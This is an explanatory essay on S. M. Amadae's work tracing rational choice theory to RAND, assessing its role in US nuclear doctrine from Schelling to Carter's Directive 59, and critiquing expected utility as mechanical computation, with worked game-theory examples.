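# S. M. Amadae on game theory, machine learning and nuclear weapons risk

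## Who S. M. Amadae is, and the RAND origins of rational choice theory

S. M. (Sonja) Amadae is a political scientist who writes about nuclear weapons and about game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Since March 2025 she has directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. In much of her work, she argues that American defence institutions sponsored a theory of rational action in the early Cold War, that social scientists then adopted it as their general account of rationality, and that it suits conflict better than cooperation.

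Amadae earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a tenured political scientist at the University of Helsinki. Her Cambridge profile, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*, also lists professorships at the Central European University, Ohio State and Swansea. She has a research affiliation with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in the Program in Science, Technology, and Society according to her website. In May 2026 she and colleagues in Cambridge and Helsinki launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons, described in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*. Her 2026 Cambridge staff page still lists her as CSER's director. She is also finishing a book on "computational tyranny", her term for how digital media increasingly envelop human communication and social relations.

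Amadae's first book, *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), traces the origins of rational choice theory. *Prisoners of Reason* (2015) examines the theory's role in US nuclear doctrine. A 2019 chapter with the Cambridge researcher Shahar Avin covers machine learning around nuclear command systems. All three works presuppose a few concepts from decision theory.

### Expected utility and the Prisoner's Dilemma

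Rational choice theory is the family of theories that explain or prescribe action as the consistent pursuit of ranked preferences. Consistency here means that a rational person's preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if she can compare any two options, and transitive if, when she prefers London to Singapore and Singapore to Cairo, she also prefers London to Cairo.

The same demand applies to gambles. Amadae (2018), in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, imagines a traveller who can have either a trip to Singapore for sure or a lottery ticket with a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Suppose her utilities, the numbers that measure how much she wants each trip, are 10 for London, 4 for Singapore and 1 for Cairo. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.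 The ticket's expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, which is less than 4, so she should take Singapore. If the chance of London rose to one in three, the ticket's expected utility would be 4, and she would be indifferent between the ticket and Singapore.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded game theory with a 1944 book, used that point of indifference to define the numbers themselves. They set the value of a sure thing by the gamble a person would only just accept in exchange for it. This puts everything the person cares about on a single scale.

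In a game, the outcome depends on several choosers at once. A dominant strategy is one that serves a player better than any alternative whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs (yours first) are these:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

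Defecting gets you 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. Defection is therefore dominant for both of you, and you each end up with 1 when you could both have had 3. If the other player cooperates with probability p, defecting has an expected utility of 4p + (1 − p) and cooperating has 3p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the value of p. Amadae calls the view behind this calculation strategic rationality, in which each actor maximises its own expected utility against others who do the same.

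### The thesis of *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy*

The RAND Corporation, a think tank in Santa Monica, California, began after the Second World War as a research arm of the US Air Force. Bunk's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* credits RAND scholars with the basics of game theory. That is too generous, since the 1944 book came before RAND, but much of the theory's early development happened there. RAND staff also pioneered systems analysis, a way of comparing whole programmes by cost and effect.

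In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy*, Amadae argues that rational choice theory grew out of RAND's attempt to make a science of military and policy decisions. She also argues that the first generation of rational choice theorists, among them the economists Kenneth Arrow and James Buchanan and the political scientist William Riker, wanted to defend American democracy against its Marxist critics. Their theory began with individuals and their preferences. According to the book's abstract on PhilPeople, the foundations of capitalist democracy came to rest on a "hyper individualist" theory of non-cooperative games, in which nobody can enforce an agreement. Amadae suspects that these ideas may now be undermining the individual liberty that the theorists set out to protect.

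Either claim could be true without the other, since a theory can begin in a military think tank without having a political function, or serve as an answer to Marx without having any military connection.

### Arrow's summer at RAND

Arrow is the best case for the thesis. He was an intern at RAND in the summer of 1948. *Arrow's impossibility theorem and the national security state* (Amadae, 2005) says his task there was to write a utility function for the entire Soviet Union. Game theorists working on nuclear war needed payoffs for both sides, but people within the Soviet Union wanted different things.

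Three imaginary Soviet officials are enough to show the difficulty. They must decide what to build, and they rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Official 1** | Bombers | Missiles | Tractors |
| **Official 2** | Missiles | Tractors | Bombers |
| **Official 3** | Tractors | Bombers | Missiles |

Bombers beat missiles by two votes to one (officials 1 and 3), missiles beat tractors (officials 1 and 2), and tractors beat bombers (officials 2 and 3). Each official's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A utility function for the group would have to give each option a higher number than the one it beats, which is impossible. If the officials vote on two options and then pit the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can decide the outcome.

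Arrow showed that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the question is which procedures can derive a collective ordering of the alternatives from people's preferences. Arrow wanted a rule that would turn any set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He added three conditions:

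- If everybody prefers x to y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how its members rank x against y, whatever they think of other options.
- No single member is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

For two or more people (any finite number) and at least three options, no such rule exists.

Amadae sometimes overstates this as a proof that democratic voting cannot reach collectively rational decisions. Arrow proved only that no rule can guarantee such decisions for every possible set of rankings. If official 3 moved bombers to the top of the list, bombers would beat both rivals and the cycle would disappear. Amadae also objects that Arrow's scheme combines fixed preferences mechanically, with no place for the public discussion that the philosopher John Dewey thought essential to democracy. Discussion might well break a cycle by changing people's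 rankings, but it isn't guaranteed to, so the theorem still holds, though it may matter much less in practice.

RAND gave Arrow the occasion for his theorem, but it is hard to find anything in the proof that serves a military purpose. Amadae's 2005 article replies to Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics who held that Cold War researchers had helped the military take decisions away from the public. She accepts that Arrow had military ties. He held a "top secret" clearance from 1949 to 1971, and she thinks he would not have produced the theorem without the Soviet assignment. But most of the theorem's content was older. She notes that the Marquis de Condorcet had found the three-voter deadlock in the eighteenth century, that welfare economists had already concluded that nobody could identify the best state of society without making value judgements, and that one economist, E. J. Mishan,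 called Arrow's result "hardly surprising". Her list could also include Duncan Black, a Scottish economist with no part in RAND's work, who published his own analysis of majority cycles in 1948, the year of Arrow's internship.

### Systems analysis goes to Washington

RAND's influence on government is easier to trace because its former staff took jobs there. When Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in 1961, RAND alumni took key posts under him and brought systems analysis with them. A systems analyst would set an objective, such as the number of bombers that survive a surprise attack, and then work out which mix of bases and aircraft would achieve it most cheaply. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson extended the approach to domestic policy by telling civilian agencies to adopt the Pentagon's new planning and budgeting system.

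Amadae's favourite episode is the TFX, a single fighter aircraft that McNamara wanted for both the Navy and the Air Force. The joint chiefs of staff opposed it unanimously. Air Force cost analysts had put 27,000 man-hours into their assessment, but McNamara preferred a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The aircraft turned into a boondoggle. Amadae thinks the story counts against Mirowski, because the RAND people and career officers such as General Curtis LeMay were opponents, not a united military imposing its way of thinking on the country. The story also causes some trouble for her own thesis of a "military origin", because the outlook that spread belonged to civilian economists whom the Air Force paid and many of its generals came to resent.

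Systems analysis is also incomplete, because it can find the cheapest means to an end but cannot choose the end. In a democracy one would expect the public to choose it, but Arrow had shown that voting may produce no coherent choice. Mirowski thought the experts chose the ends themselves. Amadae replies that Mirowski has not shown, as his argument requires, that the experts sought control over the ends of policy as well as the means.

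### Buchanan and Riker

Buchanan did much to make Arrow's theorem part of a defence of democracy, even though the theorem is awkward for voting. In a 1954 paper he concluded from it that there is no meaningful statement of the public interest, and no meaningful concept of "the public" either. He argued that this left the case for markets intact, because that case never rested on serving a public interest but on leaving individuals free to choose. The conclusion could also be used against communism, since no party can claim to embody a collective will if there isn't one.

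Arrow disagreed. He was a man of the left who was optimistic about democratic socialism, and he wrote that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice" any more than voting does. But Buchanan's reading prevailed. He helped to found public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to voters and officials, and by 1993 Charles Rowley, a member of that school, could describe the theorem as "incontrovertible support for market process". Amadae thinks the most important part of the story is how people received the theorem over the following decades. She also observes that the public choice scholars were a different group from the military's operations researchers and disliked planning of any kind. This is good history, and it considerably weakens the link to RAND.

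Riker did for political science what Buchanan did for economics. He built a school at the University of Rochester, whose origins Amadae and Bruce Bueno de Mesquita traced in a 1999 article. The school treated political events, such as voting, as the result of individuals' calculations. In 1968 Riker and Peter Ordeshook started from the formula R = pB − C, where R is the voter's net reward, p the chance that one vote decides the election, B the benefit if the right side wins, and C the cost of going to the polls. If p is one in ten million and B is worth $10,000, the expected benefit is a tenth of a cent, so almost nobody should vote. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with millions of players, because everyone on a side would rather that all of them voted, but each would rather stay at home. Riker and Ordeshook added a further term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty. The formula can then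 account for people voting, but it predicts little because D can stand for any motive.

In 1982, Riker used cycles like the officials' to argue that an election result has no clear meaning as the will of the people, but that elections can still remove rulers. This limited defence of democracy depends on cycles being common in real politics. Patty and Penn (2015), in *Debates Surrounding Social Choice*, report that Gerry Mackie argued the opposite in *Democracy Defended*, a book of some 500 pages that tried to show that virtually every published example of a real cycle is mistaken. If Mackie is right, the lesson Riker drew from Arrow's theorem is mostly wrong, though the theorem itself still holds.

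### What the origin explains

This history doesn't make the theory false. Amadae acknowledges this in the reply to Mirowski, where she writes that pointing to RAND "cannot replace the need for defeating arguments for the minimalist state". Arrow's proof is valid regardless of who funded his summer's work, and people with no interest in war have found uses for it. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem stretching to other fields*, applies it to the philosophy of science and engineering design. When an engineer ranks designs by cost, weight and safety, the three criteria act as "voters", and combining their rankings may produce a cycle. The theory's origin can still be a reason to check its assumptions. Researchers who had an enemy in mind might well assume self-interested players and no trust, and whether those assumptions fit a town council needs to be checked.

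In the 2018 chapter, Amadae argues that without military sponsorship of its early development, rational choice theory would probably never have won over economists, who were sceptical at first but among its greatest proponents by the 1980s. The evidence for this counterfactual claim is thin. Military funding can explain why the theory was developed and who learned it first, but not why economists who had never worked for the Air Force adopted it decades later. Amadae herself suggests that their existing beliefs about markets may have contributed. Settling the question would require a comparison, perhaps with countries or disciplines that received no military funding.

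Other historians have also found the picture too simple. Teresa Tomas Rangil (2006) objects to histories that tie the theory of conflict to RAND or to hawkish strategists, and cites Amadae's book among them. Her own sources include the papers of Kenneth Boulding and the Center for Research on Conflict Resolution, where academics studied conflict in the hope of preventing it. RAND itself was divided. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of its 1950s wargames, its quantitative analysts thought they could make international politics predictable, while its social scientists treated it as an art that called for judgement, and the quantitative side came to dominate.

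The book's reviewers were similarly divided. Stanley Engerman, in *Business History Review*, called the depth of reading and analysis "most impressive" and noted that Amadae had interviewed several of the scholars she wrote about. Coulter (2004), in the *Journal of Markets and Morality*, thought many parts of the book excellent but did not find a "complete and compelling defense" of the claim that rational choice gave liberal democracy its new theoretical basis. Coulter's verdict seems about right. Amadae documents the people and institutions very well and shows that the theory was available as a defence of capitalist democracy, but it is a much larger claim that liberal democracy actually came to rest on it.

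According to Amadae's 2018 chapter, RAND's own staff had grown disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s because it had failed to produce a science of warfare. Its great academic success came after that, which is the fact hardest to reconcile with a purely military explanation. The Pentagon still set up an agency for gaming simulations, though, and nuclear strategists went on using game theory to model deterrence.

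## Amadae's account of US nuclear doctrine from Schelling to Carter's 1980 directive

The nuclear chapters of *Prisoners of Reason* compare two ways of deterring an attack. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by striking. Under nuclear utilization targeting selection (NUTS), a warfighting posture, a state deters its enemy by preparing to fight and prevail in a nuclear war at every level.

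By the late 1960s both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, so mutual assured destruction (MAD) was a fact whether or not they wanted it. Yet in 1980 President Jimmy Carter, who had come to office hoping for disarmament, signed a directive that prepared the United States for a long nuclear war. Amadae (2015) traces this change to game theory in *Deterrence*, the book's chapter on Carter. She argues that anyone who accepts game theory as the complete account of rational action must judge warfighting "logically superior" to MAD.

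### From a Stag Hunt to a Prisoner's Dilemma

Her argument begins with the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 defended MAD with a Prisoner's Dilemma, as Amadae (2015), in *Assurance*, recounts. Schelling started from the assumption that both superpowers wanted peace. That makes their situation a Stag Hunt, a game in which each side most prefers mutual cooperation but defects if it expects the other to defect. The numbers here are only an illustration, and show your payoffs:

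| | The rival restrains itself | The rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **You restrain yourself** | 4 | 0 |
| **You attack** | 3 | 1 |

If you are sure that the rival will show restraint, you choose restraint too, because it is worth 4 to you and attack is worth 3. Suppose that a rival who chooses restraint attacks anyway with probability 0.6, perhaps through an accident or because you have misjudged what it wants. Restraint is then worth 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.6, and attack is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Attack was already the better reply to a rival who chooses to attack, so it is now dominant. Both sides attack and get 1, although each would have had an expected payoff of 1.6 if both had chosen restraint. The expected payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though neither side wanted to exploit the other.

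With these payoffs, that happens only if the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Below 0.5, restraint is still the best reply to restraint. Above 0.75, mutual restraint is worth less than 1, so the two sides lose nothing by attacking and there is no dilemma.

In *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a chapter of a book first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) applies the errors to both players, so either may attack when it meant to hold back. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking a restrained rival 0.4, so both hold back. Above 50 per cent, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 80 per cent, for example, mutual restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking a restrained rival 0.1.

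Amadae writes that Schelling quantified the uncertainty between the superpowers as "80% risk". This is misleading, because 0.8 is one of several values he used to see how the model behaves, not an estimate of Soviet or American intentions. His general threshold gives her more support. Both sides attack if the chance of error exceeds 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack, so if h were 0.9, a chance just above 10 per cent would be enough.

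Schelling wanted to know whether fear of attack escalates, with each side becoming more likely to attack because the other is afraid. He found that it doesn't for players who calculate. Either the original chance of a mistaken attack is enough to make someone strike, or everyone holds back.

He also worked out a remedy in a footnote. If a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, the threshold rises to 1 − Qh. With h at 0.5 and Q at 0.7 for both sides, it rises from 50 to 65 per cent. A state can therefore gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. This is a game theorist recommending reassurance on grounds of self-interest, which is hard to reconcile with Amadae's view that strategic rationality replaces reassurance with threats.

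Amadae's account of how people later used the model is more convincing. In *Prisoner's Dilemma*, she proposes testing whether each player would still defect if certain that the other would cooperate. Players would in a true Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in a Stag Hunt where they defect only out of doubt. Strategists who forgot this difference came to treat a state that wanted peace as if it wanted to exploit its rival. Amadae also draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser to point out that American planners were inconsistent in a related way, since they assumed a greedy Soviet Union but took for granted that Soviet leaders knew the United States was peaceful. In Schelling's own model, though, doubt can still be told apart from a wish to exploit, because the chance of error is a separate number that anyone can change.

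### Why MAD's threat seemed irrational

Schelling's solution to the dilemma was the missile submarine. If each side can strike back after losing its cities, neither gains from a surprise attack.

But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation would kill millions of civilians and save nobody, so it would be immoral. An enemy who expects the president to see this may not believe the threat. And if the threat deters nobody, relying on it is irrational. Even Robert Jervis, a political scientist who defended MAD for much of his career, wrote in 1979 that deterrence in such a world would not work if people were totally rational. Amadae sees the same puzzle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who has promised to cooperate has no reason to keep the promise once the other player has cooperated.

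In 1978 the philosopher Gregory Kavka turned the moral part of this problem into a paradox. He described a "special deterrent situation" that meets four conditions:

- An agent can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people if it happens.
- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The harm on each side is very large, and the threatened harm is roughly equal to the harm of the attack, or smaller.
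- If the attack came, the agent would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first three conditions make forming the intention look right, since nobody gets hurt if deterrence works. But Kavka concluded that a rational and morally good agent cannot form it, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to act on it. Instead, she could tie her decision to a mechanical device, corrupt her own character, or leave the matter to someone with fewer scruples. Amadae thinks Carter faced this predicament and ended up leaving the matter to his hawkish advisers, though she admits he had probably never heard of Kavka's papers.

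Kavka returned to the subject in 1980 and defended MAD. He compared unilateral disarmament, threatening cities, and targeting enemy forces. He argued that disarmament made Soviet domination too likely, and that targeting forces was destabilising because it looked like preparation for a first strike. The credibility problem seemed manageable because an attacker only has to fear that retaliation might come. In an invented example, if the Soviet Union's utility is 10 from an unanswered attack and −1,000 from an attack that meets retaliation, attacking has a negative expected utility once the chance of retaliation exceeds about 1 per cent.

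Amadae replies that Kavka goes beyond strategic rationality when he recommends building trust. She adds that a state known to prefer cooperation would bargain badly in a nuclear game of Chicken, where each side hopes the other will give way and a collision is worst for both. She is right about trust, but the calculation about doubt is ordinary expected utility, and it shows that a threat can deter without being very believable.

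### How Carter came to sign Directive 59

NUTS seemed to solve the problem by giving retaliation a purpose. A president could answer a limited attack with a limited strike on military targets, fighting to win, and that threat was easier to believe than a threat of mass killing for its own sake.

The policy took shape under James Schlesinger, a former RAND analyst who was Richard Nixon's Secretary of Defense. On 17 January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which ordered plans for "limited employment options". Planners would leave some targets alone at first, such as the centres of Soviet political leadership, so that the threat of destroying them later could restrain Soviet leaders during the war, an approach strategists called escalation control. Planners no longer targeted "population per se", but they did target whatever the Soviet Union would need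 to recover, much of which was in cities.

This also reveals a weakness in NUTS. Escalation control relies on a threat to destroy the remaining targets if the enemy doesn't stop. If the enemy can still reply in kind, that final threat is as suicidal as MAD's. Limited options postpone the credibility problem to a later stage of the war, and Amadae concedes too much to the strategists in claiming that NUTS solves it.

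Carter's early views were far from this doctrine. Schlesinger recalled him saying that a single Poseidon submarine carried enough retaliatory power. In 1978 Carter postponed the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill with radiation while sparing buildings, against the advice of all his national security advisers. Schlesinger, by then Carter's Secretary of Energy and responsible for producing nuclear weapons, obtained approval that November to make the bomb's components. He said the United States was then "six hours away" from having the weapon.

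Amadae's archival work on what followed is the best part of the chapter. She shows that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his staff drafted Presidential Directive 59, although historians had usually credited Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense. Brown doubted that anyone could keep even a tightly controlled nuclear strike from growing into a full-scale war. At a meeting in April 1979 he said that planning for all-out war mattered most because it was the most likely kind of nuclear war. Brzezinski answered that being able to fight only an all-out war made one more likely.

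Brzezinski's staff had little patience with Brown. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, compared Brown's view of defence to a rudderless ship, and the staff discussed how to win Brown's and Carter's approval. In their drafts, they called for forces that could fight for weeks or months and for the ability to design new strikes at short notice. They also kept an option to attack cities, which officials later cut from the version they released. On 24 July 1980 Brzezinski urged Carter to endorse the directive, and Carter signed it the next day. According to Amadae, nobody had told Carter how reluctant Brown was.

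Her case for Schlesinger's influence is more uneven. Brzezinski told Carter that Schlesinger's work in 1974 had set the basic direction, which is good evidence of continuity. But Schlesinger left the cabinet in the summer of 1979, a year before Carter signed the directive. Amadae also takes two 1978 memoranda, in which officials mention consulting "Jim" on a policy review, as signs of Schlesinger's involvement. This "Jim" could easily be Jim Thomson, a member of Brzezinski's staff who wrote to Brzezinski about nuclear matters.

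The historian Brian Auten explains Carter's change differently. In *Carter's Conversion* he argues that the president's team learned from experience and came to accept the facts of Soviet power. Amadae answers that the change came from Schlesinger's doctrine, not from the facts. The dates partly support her. Brzezinski's staff were already calling for a warfighting capability in April 1979, so the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December can't have prompted them. But the invasion may have helped persuade Carter to sign, and the learning Auten describes could have begun well before it. An election was also approaching, and in July 1980 Odom pointed out that the Republican platform contained a good deal of warfighting doctrine. The staff wanted to leave no confusion about the administration's own policy.

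On 9 September 1980, Stan Sienkiewicz sent the members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a memorandum on Carter's directive. He wrote that "MAD as an employment doctrine has never really been in force", and called the directive another step in a long evolution. The US war plan had covered most Soviet military targets since 1962. Mutual destruction was a condition both countries lived in, and for a time it guided what weapons the United States bought and what its leaders said in public, but it had not determined how the military would use those weapons.

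Amadae quotes this memorandum and accepts that the war plans had long been broad, yet she calls Carter's commitment to a lengthy nuclear war "wholly unprecedented". It may have been unprecedented as a presidential commitment. But if planners had been aiming at military targets since 1962, there was no moment when NUTS replaced MAD as the war plan, and Carter's "conversion" is less of a turning point than the chapter's argument requires.

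### Did game theory lead them there?

The officials used some of the vocabulary of deterrence theory. They discussed "stable crisis bargaining", and David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, warned that American superiority might deter Soviet attacks while encouraging the Soviet Union to build more weapons. They also relied on an annual simulation, in which the Pentagon's gaming agency wrote a hypothetical Soviet war plan that used Soviet forces in the way its analysts thought would best serve Soviet interests. In April 1979 three of Brzezinski's staff drew on this exercise to argue for a new land-based missile, and compared assured destruction to a "1914 war plan".

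This is strategic thinking in a broad sense, but a planner can ask what would serve the enemy best without knowing of the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of the officials Amadae quotes refers to that game or calculates an expected utility. Brzezinski's staff even rejected limited strikes meant to influence the enemy's mind, which they associated with Schelling. They preferred to destroy the enemy's army or its ability to fight, which they called "the First Principle of War". That idea is much older than game theory. The policy documented in the archives is compatible with Amadae's reading of game theory, but the archives do not show that game theory produced it.

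Despite this, her logical claim would still hold if game theory really did favour warfighting, but Frank Zagare, a political scientist who builds game-theoretic models of deterrence, gives good reasons to doubt that it does. In *Explaining the Long Peace* (2018), he replies to the economist Alexander Field, who had argued that deterrence worked because people are human and not entirely rational. Zagare thinks the standard Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor model of the superpowers because each player makes one choice and has no chance to retaliate, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation.

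He therefore sets out a game in which a state that is attacked can respond. The preferences are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma: winning is worth 4, the status quo 3, conflict 2 and losing 1. A state under attack will fight back, because it prefers conflict (2) to losing (1). Its rival can foresee this and does not attack, because it prefers the status quo (3) to conflict (2). The same reasoning applies to the other side. Two rational players are therefore deterred even though each would most like to win, and neither needs superiority at every level of war.

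This depends on the struck state preferring conflict to defeat. If retaliation is worse for it than giving in, as in Chicken, Amadae's credibility problem returns. So game theory alone isn't enough to decide between MAD and NUTS, because the answer depends on how a government ranks pointless revenge against surrender and how sure its enemy is of that ranking. Amadae can fairly reply that many strategists in the 1970s accepted the Prisoner's Dilemma and believed that MAD's threat was not credible, and she found no deterrence theorist of that decade who had soundly defended MAD over NUTS. That is a criticism of the strategists' assumptions, but it doesn't show that their mathematics left them no other choice.

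Jervis, who took part in the debate, was more persuaded. In an endorsement on Amadae's website, he writes that she shows how thinking of this kind "underpins" American nuclear strategy. *Sonja M. Amadae, Prisoners of Reason*, a review by the George Mason University economist Levy (2019), cites works of political economy by Adam Smith, Buchanan and others, but none on nuclear strategy.

### The argument after 2015

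Amadae has since taught the subject through the free 2026 textbook and joined newer disputes among strategists. Lieber and Press (2021), in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, challenge the old prediction that nuclear weapons would pacify international politics because countries that have them could stop competing for arms, allies and territory. In their review of the book, also titled *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, the historian Campbell Craig and Amadae (2021) object that Lieber and Press treat nuclear weapons as essentially like conventional ones. They argue that nuclear weapons change warfare because they can end human civilisation, so enemies share a risk of destruction.

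Some of the best evidence for Lieber and Press's argument comes from Amadae's history. Directive 59 shows the United States competing hard for advantage more than ten years after both sides had secured the means to retaliate. The dispute is over whether such competition makes sense. If a president could keep a nuclear war limited, forces built for limited war might be worth having. Brown, Carter's defense secretary, did not think anyone could guarantee that a nuclear war would stay limited.

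## The case against expected utility as a model of rational agents

Amadae's case against nuclear strategy rests on a wider complaint about what game theorists accept as a reason for acting. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma* chapter of *Prisoners of Reason*, Amadae retells the dilemma with two prisoners, who can stay silent (cooperate) or confess (defect), and describes five ways of thinking about the choice:

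- A commando stays silent out of honour and training, whatever the price.
- A team member stays silent because that is best for the two of them together.
- A "Platonic reasoner" stays silent because two people who reason alike must choose alike, and shared silence is better than shared confession.
- An assurance seeker would stay silent if sure of the partner, but confesses for fear of getting ten years while the partner goes free.
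- *Homo strategicus* confesses because it means less time in prison whatever the partner does.

Most game theorists endorse only the last. They reply to the Platonic reasoner, with good reason, that one prisoner's choice has no effect on the other's. The economist Ken Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, finds the same mistake in Kant's ethics and in his own mother's favourite question, "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" The commando and the team member are harder to dismiss, because neither is wrong about cause and effect. Amadae argues that the theory excludes them only because of assumptions that teachers of the game seldom state.

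### What the payoffs leave out

One assumption of expected utility theory is that only outcomes count. A year in prison has the same value to a strategic actor whether she got it by keeping a promise or by breaking one, so having made a promise does not in itself give her a reason to keep it.

The rule against harming others disappears in the same way. In 1985 the philosopher Richmond Campbell described a "high-stakes" Prisoner's Dilemma. If neither prisoner confesses, both go free with $1,000. If one confesses, that prisoner goes free with $10,000 and the other dies slowly under torture. If both confess, both die quickly but painfully. Campbell concluded that rational prisoners would both confess. Amadae replies that many readers would prefer $1,000 with no victim to $10,000 with one. Such readers would be in a Stag Hunt, and would stay silent if they could trust each other. Anyone who prefers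 the extra $9,000 had already given up the no-harm rule before the game began.

The ability to harm the other side can be an asset in bargaining. In John Nash's theory, the terms of a deal depend on what each side would get if talks failed. Suppose two people are dividing $100, care only about money, and get nothing if they disagree. Nash's solution maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal, so each gets $50. Now suppose the first person can make the second lose $20 if they disagree. The first person's share x then maximises x × (120 − x), so the first gets $60 and the second gets $40. Amadae found this reasoning in a 1967 report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where John Mayberry applied it to arms talks and recommended threats over simple self-protection.

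Expected utility theory also assumes that everything a player values fits on one scale. Amadae objects that hope, friendship and reconciliation are not scarce goods that one person can only gain at another's expense. This objection conflates putting goods on a single scale with treating them as scarce. In a Stag Hunt, each player's payoffs fit on a single scale, yet both players can have their favourite outcome at once. The scarcity comes from the separate practice of basing payoffs on something tangible.

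Amadae documents well how game theorists substitute money and other measurable rewards for utility. In their 1957 textbook, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa turned a game played for dollars into a Prisoner's Dilemma by treating money as utility. They knew that this might seem "too gross an abuse of the utility notion", and asked doubtful readers to imagine players who cared only about their own expected winnings. Later authors kept using the method, often without the warning. Other applications use food, energy or military advantage instead of money. Amadae writes that a player's utilities are then "three times removed" from what matters to her, because they cover only outcomes, only measurable rewards, and usually only rewards that can pass from one person to another.

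Finally, each actor in the model maximises alone. Amadae gives the example of a car sale, which game theorists model as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this model, buyer and seller would each most like to have both the car and the cash, and only the threat of punishment makes either of them deliver. Adam Smith's trader, as Amadae reads him, prefers a fair exchange to cheating, provided the other party is honest too. The model accommodates neither this kind of fair play nor thinking as a member of a team, though both are motives for keeping one's side of a bargain.

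### Rationality as computation

The 2018 chapter adds a different charge. Amadae argues there that choosing by expected utility is a computation, and that whoever carries it out needs no understanding of the problem. She lists four criteria for a procedure of this kind:

- A finite set of precise instructions, written in a finite set of symbols, is enough to state it.
- Anyone who follows it without error gets the same result every time, in a limited number of steps.
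- A human being could complete it without a machine.
- The one who calculates needs no grasp of what the instructions mean.

She attributes these criteria to the Church–Turing thesis, but strictly they define an "effective procedure". The thesis is that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, can carry out any such procedure. The criteria still describe expected utility well enough. Once somebody has written down the traveller's utilities for London, Singapore and Cairo, and the odds on the lottery ticket, a clerk who has never heard of these cities can calculate the expected utility by multiplying and adding. Binmore took the position Amadae attacks, writing that it is natural to model a rational player as "a suitably programmed computing machine".

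Amadae draws on two philosophers to argue against this view. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a rule does not by itself settle how to apply it. In his example, a pupil who has learned to add 2 reaches 1,000, continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and sincerely believes he is going on in the same way. A second rule for interpreting the first could also be misread, so at some point people must rely on a shared understanding of what the rule is for. John Searle made a related point about machines in 1980. He imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese perfectly by matching symbols according to a rulebook, without understanding any of his answers.

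Amadae concludes that if rational choice needs no understanding, the theory does not distinguish a human decision-maker from a machine. She thinks this made the theory a good fit for nuclear command. Planners expected a war to kill commanders and cut communications, so they had a use for decisions that other people or computers could carry out from instructions. Someone who only follows instructions also never needs to ask whether the war could achieve anything.

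Expected utility theory does fit automation, but the argument proves less than Amadae wants. The clerk's work starts only after somebody has decided that London is worth 10 and Cairo 1, and has judged the odds. Those steps take understanding, and the theory leaves them to the person choosing. A thoughtful person and a machine can both pass its test of consistency, just as a mathematician and a pocket calculator can both add correctly. Many games also fail the second criterion. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing course alone, and the standard theory often gives no single instruction for choosing between them. Amadae notes that game theorists can guarantee a single solution only in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Disarmament is not zero-sum, so the theory leaves room for judgement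 in the case that worries her most.

### A promise kept

Suppose Ann and Ben play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and promise each other that they will cooperate. Ann then learns that Ben has cooperated. Is she irrational if she keeps her word and gets 3, when she could defect and get 4?

Binmore replies that the example misdescribes Ann. If she prefers keeping her word, then 4 was never her payoff for breaking it, and she was playing a different game. Defecting raises her payoff by only 1, so if guilt over breaking a promise lowers it by more than 1, cooperation becomes her dominant strategy. If guilt lowers her payoff by 2, but only when Ben has kept his side, she gets 2 from defecting against a cooperator and 3 from cooperating with one. Against a defector, she still gets 1 from defecting and 0 from cooperating, so her payoffs are those of a Stag Hunt.

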